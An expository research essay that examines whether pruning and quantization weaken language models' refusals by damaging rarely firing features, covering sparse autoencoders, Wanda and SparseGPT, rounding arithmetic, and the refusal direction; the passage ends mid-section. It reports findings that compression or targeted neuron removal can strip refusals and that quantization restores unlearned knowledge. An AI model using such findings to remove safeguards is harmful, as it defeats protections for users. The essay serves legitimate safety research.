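# Are rarely activated features more fragile when language models are compressed? Refusal, uncertainty and the rare-firing hypothesis

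## The hypothesis and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and its behaviour depends on millions or billions of stored numbers called weights. Developers and hosting companies often compress a model before deploying it so that it needs less memory and runs faster. Pruning, one way to compress a model, sets some of the weights to zero. Quantization, another, stores the weights with fewer bits, which rounds each one to the nearest value on a coarse grid. Both methods change the weights after the model has been trained to refuse harmful requests and to signal when it is unsure of an answer.

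A model may refuse reliably when a developer tests it at full precision, but a compressed copy deployed later can apparently lose refusals while keeping its general ability. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) found ten compressed versions of small open models whose text quality held roughly steady or rose while refusals fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. According to Kadadekar, quantization is now part of the default deployment path for models that run locally or on a tight budget, and people often screen the compressed copy for quality first and for safety later, if at all.

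The people who compress a model are often not the people who tested it. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in a 2025 blog post that most AI labs leave quantization and format conversion to the community and to third-party providers. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the open Kimi models, has published six checks for such providers, described in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. One of them, a mathematics test with long answers, is partly meant to catch damage from quantization, but none of them tests refusals.

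Average scores can hide many changes in a model's answers. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a result by Dutta and colleagues, who found that 5 to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong under quantization, while overall accuracy fell by less than 2% because gains and losses mostly cancelled. It would therefore be useful to know what compression damages first. One answer is the rare-firing hypothesis, which holds that safety-relevant behaviour rests on internal features that are active on few inputs, and that compression damages such features more than others.

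### Features and how researchers find them

For each token, each layer of the model computes a list of *d* numbers, called activations, which define a point in *d*-dimensional space. A feature is a direction in that space that represents one recognisable property of the input or the planned output, such as the text being in French or the user wanting help with something dangerous.

Models seem to hold many more features than they have dimensions. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) credits this idea, the superposition hypothesis, to Elhage and colleagues. A toy case shows how it could work, with three features represented by three arrows drawn from the centre of a sheet of paper, 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, a reading along either of the other arrows gives −0.5, and a network that discards negative readings still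 gets the right answer. When the first and second are both active at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. Sharing space therefore causes little error as long as the features seldom fire together, which makes rare features good candidates for sharing. This may be part of the intuition behind the rare-firing hypothesis, since a feature that shares space with others looks as if a small disturbance could drown it out.

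Because features need not line up with single neurons, researchers extract them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few features out of a large dictionary. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, use this version:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{TopK}(\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{enc}}\hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}},\; k)$$

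$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\mathrm{rec}} = \mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the activation vector, rescaled to zero mean and unit variance. The encoder, in the first line, computes a score for every feature in the dictionary, keeps the *k* largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder, in the second line, multiplies each remaining feature's direction by its score and adds the results. The sum should be close to the original vector. In this study the dictionary had eight times as many features as the vector had dimensions, and *k* was 64. Other designs use a threshold instead of a fixed count.

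The features an SAE finds depend to a worrying degree on the particular SAE used. Duan cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on identical data from different random starting points learned substantially different features.

Feature *j* fires on token *t* when its value $z_j(t)$ is above zero. Its firing rate is the share of the *N* tokens in a text sample on which this happens:

$$f_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\mathbf{1}[z_j(t) > 0]$$

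A feature that fires on 1,000 tokens out of 500,000 has a firing rate of 0.002. Its peak activation is the highest value it reaches in the same sample. Both numbers depend on the sample as well as the feature. A feature for dangerous requests would almost never fire on encyclopaedia articles but would fire often on a list of harmful prompts, so a firing rate means little unless we know what text it was measured on.

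A behaviour usually needs more than one feature. A circuit is a set of connected model components that carry out one behaviour. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes activation patching, a common way to look for circuits. The researcher runs the model on a clean input and on a corrupted one, copies one component's activations from the clean run into the corrupted run, and checks whether the original behaviour comes back. If it does, the component counts as part of the circuit. A refusal plausibly involves some components that detect that the request is harmful, some that make the model less likely to answer, and some that produce the wording.

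### What compression does to the weights

A layer multiplies its input vector *x* by a matrix of weights *W*. Compression replaces *W* with *W* + Δ*W*, so the layer's output shifts by Δ*W x*. Compression methods differ in how they determine Δ*W*.

Magnitude pruning goes by the size of the weight alone:

$$\widehat{W}_{ij} = \begin{cases} W_{ij} & \text{if } |W_{ij}| \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

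The user picks a sparsity, the share of weights to set to zero, and this determines the threshold τ. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a review of the field, describes this scheme as among the simplest and most effective. Weights usually follow a bell curve centred on zero, so there are many small ones to remove.

Activation-aware pruning also takes into account the inputs that a weight receives. The Wanda method scores each weight by

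$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert x_j \rVert$$

where the second factor, the input norm, measures the overall size of input *j* across a sample of text, the calibration set. Within each row of the matrix the lowest-scoring weights go. Borobia and colleagues used 300,000 tokens of educational web text as their calibration set. SparseGPT, another activation-aware method, prunes in a single pass and adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the ones it removes.

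The simplest form of quantization is round-to-nearest. For *b* bits, and for the row of weights that feeds one output, Duan computes

$$s = \frac{\max_i |W_i|}{2^{b-1}-1}, \qquad \widehat{W}_i = s \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{W_i}{s}\right)$$

with the rounded whole numbers confined to the range from $-2^{b-1}$ to $2^{b-1}-1$. At four bits (INT4) that range is −8 to 7, and the step *s* is the largest weight divided by 7.

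The table uses a row of five weights: 0.70, −0.32, 0.04, 0.11 and −0.06. The step is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10. Dividing the weights by the step gives 7, −3.2, 0.4, 1.1 and −0.6, which round to 7, −3, 0, 1 and −1. Multiplying these integers by the step gives the last line of the table. The input norms in the table are invented, and both pruning methods remove two of the five weights.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
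|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.70 | −0.32 | 0.04 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| After magnitude pruning | 0.70 | −0.32 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Input norm | 2 | 2 | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| Wanda score | 1.40 | 0.64 | 1.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| After Wanda | 0.70 | −0.32 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| After four-bit rounding | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

Wanda keeps the tiny third weight because its input is large. Rounding sets that weight to zero, as magnitude pruning does, because anything smaller than half a step rounds to zero. The result also depends on the other weights in the row. If the first weight were 1.40, the step would double to 0.20, the fourth weight would go from 0.11 to 0.20 and the fifth would become zero. The widely used methods GPTQ and AWQ do more to limit the error, but they also put weights on a coarse grid.

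Engineers commonly judge the result by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token $w_t$ that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it had to pick among ten equally likely tokens; lower is better. The usual test text is ordinary prose such as Wikipedia articles. Hardly any of it is a harmful request, so a model could stop refusing altogether with very little effect on the number.

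### The argument in three steps

With these terms in place, the rare-firing hypothesis comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. The features that carry safety signals fire on few inputs.
2. Compression damages features that fire on few inputs more than it damages others.
3. So compression damages safety-relevant behaviour before it damages general ability.

Premise (1) sounds like common sense, because few of the requests that a model receives are dangerous. Premise (2) is appealing because compression methods, and the scores engineers use to judge them, tend to depend on average behaviour, and a rare event adds little to an average. Something close to (2) holds by design for one kind of compression. A mixture-of-experts model splits each layer into many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. One way to shrink such a model, which *Higher-order pruning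 of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) lists, is to delete the experts that the fewest tokens reach. But this rule applies to whole sub-networks, so it doesn't show whether (2) holds for features in a model whose weights have been pruned one by one or rounded.

Even if both premises hold, (3) does not quite follow. The damage to the rare features must be large enough to change the model's output, and other features must be unable to compensate for it. General ability must also depend less on rare features than safety does. This last assumption isn't obvious, because much of a model's usefulness comes from knowledge that few questions require.

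The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false, and this matters more for interpreting the evidence. Suppose (1) is false and refusal depends on a feature that is active to some degree on every prompt. When the model starts its answer, it assigns a probability to each possible opening. If the refusing opening is only slightly more probable than the complying one, a small shift from compression can reverse their order. The same shift would not change the model's answer to a question whose right answer leads by a wide margin. Refusals would then fail first, even though no rare feature was involved.

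Evidence from other tasks suggests that margins do work this way. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, measured how far the right answer led its closest competitor in undamaged models, then damaged the models with noise, pruning and quantization. In every model, tasks with smaller leads tended to fail earlier, with rank correlations between 0.58 and 0.73. Accuracy before the damage was a weaker predictor in six of seven models, so task difficulty alone doesn't explain the order. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* cites a similar result from Hua and colleagues, who tested 50 quantized models for social bias and found that answers given with high uncertainty were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones. These studies don't show whether refusals have small margins, and Wang and Bagci limit their claims to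 short answers.

Or suppose that (2) is false and compression leaves the rare features intact. Refusal could still fail because compression damaged a common feature, perhaps one that marks a passage as an instruction from the user, if refusing is more sensitive to that damage than answering is. A drop in refusals after compression is therefore evidence for (3) but almost no evidence for (1) or (2). Testing the premises requires measuring how often the features fire and how compression changes them.

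### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Much of the confusion about the hypothesis comes from the words "rare" and "sparse", which are used for at least four different things. Two of these are a low firing rate and a low peak activation, and a feature can have one without the other. One feature may be active on a single token in ten thousand but reach a very high value each time, while another is faintly active on every third token. Compression adds error to the activations, and a faint signal is easier to lose in that error, however often it occurs. Duan uses rarity and peak activation as separate predictors of whether a feature survives compression, which makes it possible to test which of them matters.

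Rarity in the training data is a property of the text, and it differs from how rarely a feature activates. Wang and Bagci measure it by counting how often an answer occurs in a large open training corpus, without using an SAE. An obscure fact may well depend on frequently activated features. For example, recalling the capital of a small island state presumably uses the same country and capital features as recalling the capital of France. Refusals are also hard to classify as rare or common, because they may be scarce in web text but plentiful in later safety training.

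For safety, the property with the most evidence is that it occupies few weights. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) compared two versions of a model, one with an extra round of training on human preferences and one without. Copying the activations of about 20,000 neurons from the first into the second recovered over 90% of the first version's safety performance. Those neurons made up 5.7% of the total in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) sums up several studies in which removing 1 to 5% of neurons badly weakened safety with little effect on general capability.

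That is good evidence that a small part of the network carries much of the safety behaviour. It doesn't show how often that part is active, because a neuron that helps distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones might respond to every prompt. The removal experiments are also a poor model of ordinary compression, since the experimenter picks neurons for their role in safety and a pruning method does not. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Boyi Wei and colleagues pruned the neurons that mattered least for safety, and the model became slightly safer. So the harm depends on which weights are removed, and we can't predict from the number of safety neurons which ones Wanda or four-bit quantization will affect.

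### Where the idea comes from

The idea that compression does the most harm on unusual cases goes back at least to *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019), which found that compressed image classifiers kept their overall accuracy but failed on a small minority of atypical pictures, the "long-tail of less frequent instances". *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), a study of pruned network-intrusion detectors, treats it as established that pruning hurts rare classes. A second line of work concerns safety. Summarizing earlier research, *When Compression Breaks Safety, Interpretability Reveals The Fix* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) says that safety-aligned models often lose some of their trustworthiness after compression, though *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that quantization sometimes makes a model refuse more. Combining the two lines of work leads naturally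 to the rare-firing hypothesis.

Explicit statements of the rare-firing hypothesis are hard to find, and those that exist give only part of it, leaving out how often features fire. Elluru and colleagues write that safety mechanisms "often rely on sparse, fragile internal pathways", which is about how much of the network is involved, though their experiments then found refusal spread across many components. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) blames magnitude pruning for "stripping lower-magnitude alignment weights". This is a claim about small weights, similar to that of *Junk DNA Hypothesis* (2023), which argued that the small weights people take for useless matter most on difficult tasks.

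Two studies give the clearest sign that researchers expected rare features to be fragile, though both found otherwise. Borobia and colleagues report that rarely firing features survived pruning far better than frequent ones, and call the result "counter-intuitive". Duan considers the expectation but rejects it, because rarer features were no more fragile under quantization after accounting for how strongly a feature fires.

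## Theory: what each compression method should do to rarely used weights

Whether compression should damage rare features more than common ones depends on which weight changes the method penalizes least. This varies by method, and simple arithmetic can explain most of it.

### Perturbation energy

Compression shifts a layer's output by δ = Δ*W x*. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, take the squared length of this shift, average it over typical inputs, and call the result the perturbation energy:

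$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \delta \rVert^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \Delta W x \rVert^2\big]$$

Written out, the squared length is a sum over pairs of inputs:

$$\lVert \Delta W x \rVert^2 = x^\top \Delta W^\top \Delta W x = \sum_{j,k} (\Delta W^\top \Delta W)_{jk}\, x_j x_k$$

The change Δ*W* is the same for every token, so only the products $x_j x_k$ need averaging. If *C* is the matrix of those averages, with $C_{jk} = \mathbb{E}[x_j x_k]$, then

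$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big(\Delta W\, C\, \Delta W^\top\big)$$

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, here one for each output of the layer. The diagonal of *C* holds the mean square of each input. The other entries measure how strongly two inputs rise and fall together.

The same quantity can also be split by direction. If $v_i$ are the principal directions of the input and $\lambda_i$ is the mean squared input along each of them, then

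$$\varepsilon^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i \lVert \Delta W v_i \rVert^2$$

So the energy weights damage along a direction in proportion to how much input usually lies along it. Damage along a direction the model seldom uses adds almost nothing to the energy.

Gupte and colleagues use the energy to bound how much worse an SAE trained on the original model can reconstruct the activations of the pruned one. Their proof assumes that a small shift in the activations causes only a small shift in the SAE's output. That assumption fails for an SAE that keeps a fixed number of top scores, like the one Borobia and colleagues used, because a tiny shift can replace one feature with another. The bound is also an average over tokens, so it can't be used to identify which features are damaged.

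### Three approximations to the same quantity

In this framework, the three pruning methods differ in how much of *C* they use. Magnitude pruning minimises the sum of the squared deleted weights, which is equivalent to replacing *C* with the identity matrix. This is right only if all inputs are equally large and unrelated. Wanda uses only the diagonal of *C*. SparseGPT uses the whole matrix but finds only an approximate solution.

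*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Wanda, points out that the inputs in language models vary greatly in size, with a few internal dimensions carrying values about 100 times the typical size.

The off-diagonal entries matter when inputs move together. Suppose two inputs both have a mean square of 1, the average of their product is 0.9, and their weights are 0.3 and −0.3. Their contributions to the output mostly cancel, so deleting both weights causes a mean squared output error of only 0.09 + 0.09 − 2 × 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.018. The Wanda estimate is 0.18, which is ten times too high.

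Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, give the formula for adjusting the other weights in a row after removing weight *m*, and for the error that is left:

$$\delta_m = -\frac{w_m}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}\, H^{-1}_{:,m}, \qquad \varepsilon_m = \frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}$$

Here *H* is the matrix of input products summed over the calibration set, so it equals *C* up to a constant factor. In the two-input example, deleting the first weight without changing the second would give an error of 0.09. The formula changes the second weight from −0.3 to −0.03, which reduces the error to 0.017. Sun and colleagues show that if we keep only the diagonal of *H*, the SparseGPT error becomes the square of the Wanda score.

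Pruning methods that use more of *C* preserve more general ability. When Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, its average accuracy over seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 46.9% with magnitude pruning, but only to 54.2% with Wanda and 54.9% with SparseGPT. Gupte and colleagues found a similar gap between magnitude pruning and the other two methods when they measured how well SAEs still worked after pruning.

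### What the average means for a rare feature

Perturbation energy can be low even when a rare feature is seriously damaged. The following numbers illustrate this, assuming that each feature has its own input.

One feature has an activation of 10 on one token in 10,000 and zero on the rest, so its mean square is 100 / 10,000 = 0.01. Another has an activation of 1 on half of all tokens and zero on the rest, so its mean square is 0.5. The Wanda score is proportional to the square root of the mean square, so with equal weights the rare feature scores √50, or about seven, times lower than the common one. Wanda therefore removes the rare feature's weight first, even though deleting a weight of 0.1 shifts the output by 1.0 when the rare feature fires and by only 0.1 when the common one does.

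Deleting fifty such rare features removes as much energy as deleting one common feature. One rare feature would need an activation of about 71 to match the common one's score. The score depends on the firing rate times the squared activation, so a rare feature can be safe if it activates strongly enough. Elluru and colleagues similarly write that Wanda preferentially preserves "high-usage" connections.

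The scores also depend on the calibration set. Sun and colleagues used 128 sequences of web text, each 2,048 tokens long, or about 260,000 tokens in total. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire about 26 times. One that fires on one token in a million would most likely not fire at all, and its weight would then score zero, however large it was. This could happen to a feature for dangerous requests simply because the calibration text contains none.

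The effect is probably weaker in a real model, for two reasons. Features usually share inputs, so a rare feature's inputs may have large norms because common features also use them. Wanda then keeps many weights on those inputs, although it selects them because of the common features. Wanda also ranks weights within each row, so an output that depends mostly on rare features keeps the same share of its weights as any other output.

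### Do rare features have small weights?

Magnitude pruning does not depend on how often a feature fires, so it would damage rare features most only if their weights were smaller. Weight decay, a common training technique that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, could plausibly make them smaller.

A model with a single weight shows how this works. A feature is active with probability *p*, always at strength 1, and the weight *w* should pass it on at strength 1. Any shortfall adds to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, and so does the size of the weight, multiplied by the decay strength *d*:

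$$L(w) = \tfrac{p}{2}(1-w)^2 + \tfrac{d}{2}w^2$$

The slope of this function is −*p*(1 − *w*) + *dw*. Setting it to zero gives the best weight:

$$w^* = \frac{p}{p+d}$$

With *d* = 0.001 (an arbitrary choice), the weight hardly depends on the firing rate until the feature becomes about as rare as the decay is strong, and then it shrinks quickly:

| Firing rate | Best weight |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.998 |
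| 1 in 100 | 0.91 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09 |

Magnitude pruning would delete the last of these weights long before the others. But if the feature has activation *a* instead of 1, *p* becomes *pa*² in the formula, so strong activation can make up for rarity, as it can in the Wanda score. The feature from the earlier illustration, with activation 10 on one token in 10,000, would have a weight of 0.91. The relevant *p* is the feature's firing rate during training, including safety training.

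The one-weight model assumes plain gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Developers usually train language models with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which weakens the effect of rarity by dividing each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's recent size. Suppose one weight gets a gradient of size *g* in every batch of training text and another gets it in one batch out of 100. The second weight's average gradient is *g*/100, but its root-mean-square gradient is *g*/10. On average, plain gradient descent therefore pushes the rare weight a hundredth as hard as the common one, while Adam pushes it a tenth as hard.

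The disadvantage nearly disappears if the feature appears in every batch. A batch of a million tokens would contain about 100 cases of a feature that fires on one token in 10,000. The gradient is then small but steady, and Adam divides it by its own size, which makes the update about as large as any other weight's. AdamW, a widely used variant, applies weight decay separately, without this division, so the balance shifts further towards keeping the rare weight.

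Adaptive optimisers don't fully remove the effect. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) trained models of 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews, using AdamW with different amounts of weight decay. More decay made predictions of rare tokens much worse but barely changed those of frequent tokens. When the decay went from 0 to 1, the average loss rose from 0.051 to 0.068, while the loss with every distinct token counted equally rose from 0.066 to 0.163. At a more usual decay of 0.1, the equally weighted loss was only 0.070. Pinto and colleagues measured losses, not weight sizes, and a rare token is not the same as a rare feature, so their results only indirectly support the idea that rare features have small weights.

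Adam can also disadvantage rare items. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) studies the last layer, which assigns a probability to each token. A rare token gets a small downward push on most steps and a large upward push on the few steps where it is the right answer. Adam's running estimate of gradient size is largest just after the token appears, so Adam shrinks the upward push most. The token's predicted probability therefore settles below its true frequency, which doesn't happen with plain gradient descent.

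For a simplified version of Adam and a token that appears at regular intervals, Kar derives the ratio of the learned probability to the true frequency:

$$\rho(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2(e^{\kappa/2}-1)}$$

Here κ is the average gap between a token's appearances divided by the length of the optimiser's memory, both in training steps. At κ = 1, the token's predicted probability is 77% of its true value, and at κ = 10 it is only 3%. When tokens arrived at random, the shortfall at large κ was even greater. But Kar's formula measures batch size in tokens, so with batches of millions of tokens, the problem would affect only extremely rare tokens. The formula also applies to the output layer, so it provides little evidence about features in the middle of the network.

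### What toy models of superposition suggest

The one-weight model leaves out competition for space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to squeeze many artificial features into a few dimensions and recover them afterwards. For a purely linear network, they write the loss as roughly

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\big(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\big)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

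where $W_i$ is the direction that represents feature *i* and $I_i$ is the feature's importance. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second, interference, grows when their directions overlap. A network that discards negative readings can avoid part of the interference, as in the example of three arrows on a sheet of paper.

According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), the expected benefit of representing a feature is proportional to how often it occurs, so representing a rare feature reduces the loss only a little. But a rare feature also causes little interference, because two unrelated features that each fire on 1% of tokens fire together on only one token in 10,000.

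In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues stored five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time. The features' directions formed a regular pentagon. When the researchers made one feature rarer, it took up less space and the others moved closer to it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed abruptly to two pairs of opposite directions, with no direction for the rare feature.

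*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) adds weight decay to a toy model whose features differ in frequency. The network represented more features with less decay, so weight decay seems to affect which features get a direction at all, as well as how large their weights are.

These results count somewhat against the rare-firing hypothesis for magnitude pruning. In the toy models, features tended to have either a direction of about full length or none, so a rare feature that the network represents needn't have small weights. The results also suggest a different weakness, which would apply to every compression method. A rare feature has less space around it, so a smaller error might be enough to confuse it with its neighbours. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear what carries over from their small networks to real ones.

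### Rounding and weak signals

Elluru and colleagues model quantization as adding a small, bounded error to every weight. With round-to-nearest, the error on a weight lies between −*s*/2 and *s*/2, where *s* is the step of the grid. If the errors are spread evenly over this range and unrelated to each other, the average squared error in one output is

$$\frac{s^2}{12}\,\lVert x \rVert^2$$

The error from rounding depends on the step size and the size of the current input. It doesn't depend on how often a feature fires, although a feature with tiny weights could still be damaged because rounding sets them to zero.

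How strongly the feature fires does matter. In a row whose largest weight is 0.5, the four-bit step is 0.5 / 7, or about 0.071, and the typical error per weight is 0.071 / √12, or about 0.021. If the feature's weight is 0.3 and the vector of all other inputs has a length of 20, an activation of 1 contributes 0.3 to the output, which is less than the typical output error of 0.41. An activation of 10 contributes 3, about 6.5 times the typical error of 0.46.

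Feature frequency matters again in more elaborate quantization methods. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how GPTQ uses the inverse of *H* to adjust weights, much as SparseGPT does, and how AWQ chooses its scaling to reduce the error on a calibration set. Both should therefore favour features that are common in the calibration text. I expect the effect to be milder than in pruning, since no weight moves very far, but Gupte and colleagues leave the theory for quantization to future work.

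### A rival explanation: small updates

Rounding could also damage safety for a reason unrelated to rare features. Safety training starts from a model that can already write fluent text, and it may change the model's weights only slightly. If those changes are much smaller than the grid step, rounding could erase them.

Suppose safety training raised each weight in the same row by 0.002. The step is 0.071, and a weight's rounded value changes only if the weight crosses a boundary between two grid points. If the weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, about 3% of them (0.002 / 0.071) cross one. The other 97% round to the same values as before safety training.

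Rounding erases the change to about 97% of the weights, but on average it preserves the total size of the update, because a weight that crosses a rounding boundary moves by a whole step, about 36 times the intended change. Over 1,000 weights, the intended changes add up to 2.0. After rounding, about 28 weights move by 0.071 each, which also adds up to 2.0. The rounded update is much coarser, though. If 4,000 equal inputs all push an output in the same direction, the total change is typically off by about 9%. With only ten inputs, the typical error is nearly twice the intended total change.

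Rounding preserves the average update only if the weights are spread evenly between rounding boundaries, and often they aren't. If they follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 93% of them lie within half a step of zero. Few are close enough to a boundary for the update to move them across it, so the average update shrinks to a little under 60% of its intended size. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it shrinks to about 1%. A single very large weight can therefore erase nearly all of a small update to its row, because it increases the step size for the whole row.

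The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from unlearning, or training a finished model to lose particular knowledge. Zhang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on news articles and the Harry Potter books. With the methods that also try to preserve general ability, the models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, and 83% after four-bit quantization. GPTQ and AWQ did no better than simple rounding.

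In the same study, four-bit rounding raised one unlearned model's score on questions about the news articles from 27.1 to 50.9, close to the quantized original's 54.4. The score of a model retrained without the articles rose only from 33.1 to 36.0, which is evidence against the idea that quantization raises such scores in general.

Eight-bit quantization brought back little of the knowledge. This fits the arithmetic. At eight bits, the step in the example is 0.5 / 127, or about 0.004, so a change of 0.002 alters the rounded value about half the time. Zhang and colleagues write that a change must exceed the step to have an effect, which is too strict. *QUAIL* (2026) more accurately says that a change smaller than half a step has a significant probability of leaving the rounded weight the same.

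Unlearning updates seem to be small. Zhang and colleagues list learning rates (which scale each training step) of at most 0.00001 in three common benchmarks, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) compared the size of updates with the narrowest gap between values on a four-bit grid. Methods based on preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour some answers over others, changed almost every weight by far less than that gap, because they penalise the model for drifting from a frozen copy of itself.

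Larger changes to fewer weights survive rounding better. When Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the network most relevant to the unwanted knowledge, much less of that knowledge came back after rounding, though some versions of the model lost other abilities. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) found that concentrating the update in selected layers pushed more weights across a rounding boundary. The size of the changes may not be the only explanation. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) attributes the problem to sharp curvature of the loss around the unlearned model, which lets even a small change to the weights undo the forgetting.

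It's unclear how far this carries over to refusals. Safety training also commonly uses preference optimisation with a penalty for drifting, so its updates could be similarly small. But refusal training probably uses more data and more steps than a typical unlearning run, and refusals may depend on larger changes. Pruning should also affect small updates differently, because magnitude pruning and Wanda leave every surviving weight unchanged, including whatever safety training added to it.

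### Predictions for each method

The four accounts can all be true at once, but they predict different patterns of damage:

| Account | Magnitude pruning | Wanda and SparseGPT | Four-bit round-to-nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method protects average output | Firing rate makes no difference | Rare features suffer more, unless they are strong | Firing rate makes no difference |
| Rare features have small weights | Rare features suffer more | Rare features suffer more | Rare features suffer more, as small weights round to zero |
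| Rounding error drowns weak signals | Does not apply | Does not apply | Weak features suffer more, whether rare or common |
| Safety training made only small changes | No special loss | No special loss | The model drifts back towards its earlier behaviour |

The entries for Wanda and SparseGPT compare rare features with common ones under the same method. Both methods do less damage overall than magnitude pruning, so Wanda could damage a rare feature more than it damages common ones and still damage it less than magnitude pruning would.

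Distinguishing rare features from weak ones requires measuring both firing rates and peak activations. The small-update account is easier to distinguish from the other explanations. If it is right, the loss should be much smaller at eight bits than at four, and other behaviors learned late in training, such as a particular answer format, should weaken along with refusals even if they appear in every reply.

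Changing the calibration set would test the account based on average output. Adding harmful requests to the set raises the measured input norms of any feature that responds to them, so Wanda and SparseGPT should preserve refusals better. Magnitude pruning and round-to-nearest use no calibration text, so they would produce the same compressed model either way.

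## Do refusal and uncertainty signals fire rarely?

Premise (1) of the rare-firing hypothesis is that the features behind safety signals fire on few inputs. The rarity of dangerous requests makes this appealing but doesn't establish it, because a model could estimate the harm in every request and refuse only when the estimate is high. A smoke detector works this way, measuring the air all day even though fires are rare.

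### The refusal direction

Much of the research on refusal starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which found one direction in the activations of chat models that largely controls whether they refuse. To compute it, researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. They record the activations at one layer and one token position, usually just before the answer begins, and subtract the averages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) writes this as

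$$\mathbf{r}_{i,l} = \frac{1}{|D_{\mathrm{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\mathrm{harmful}}} \mathbf{x}_{i,l}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\mathrm{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\mathrm{harmless}}} \mathbf{x}_{i,l}(t)$$

where $\mathbf{x}_{i,l}(t)$ is the activation vector for request *t* at position *i* in layer *l*. A few dozen requests are enough. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, used 32 of each kind. When they drew new samples from the same category of requests, the directions had an average cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

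A request's score is then how far its activations lie along the direction. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, and harmful requests averaged (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2). The difference is (4, 0), so the score is the first coordinate. Harmful requests score 5 on average, harmless ones score 1, and a new request at (3, 7) scores 3, halfway between the two averages.

Every request gets a score along the refusal direction, so the direction has no firing rate in the sense that an SAE feature does. A signal can also occupy little of the network without firing rarely. In a model with 2,048 activations per layer, the refusal direction takes up one dimension out of 2,048, yet every token has a value along it. The same could be true of the small share of neurons that carries much of a model's safety behaviour.

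This doesn't prove that the model itself computes a graded signal. If a feature were off for every harmless request and fully on for every harmful one, subtracting the averages would still produce a direction. Distinguishing a graded signal from an on-off one requires evidence about individual features, or about how the model behaves between the extremes.

### Harm and refusal are separate signals

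Refusal involves at least two signals. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found separate sets of SAE features for harm and for refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The harm features act first. Turning them down suppressed the refusal features much more than turning down random features did, with suppression rates of 0.48 against 0.05 in Gemma and 0.51 against 0.19 in Llama.

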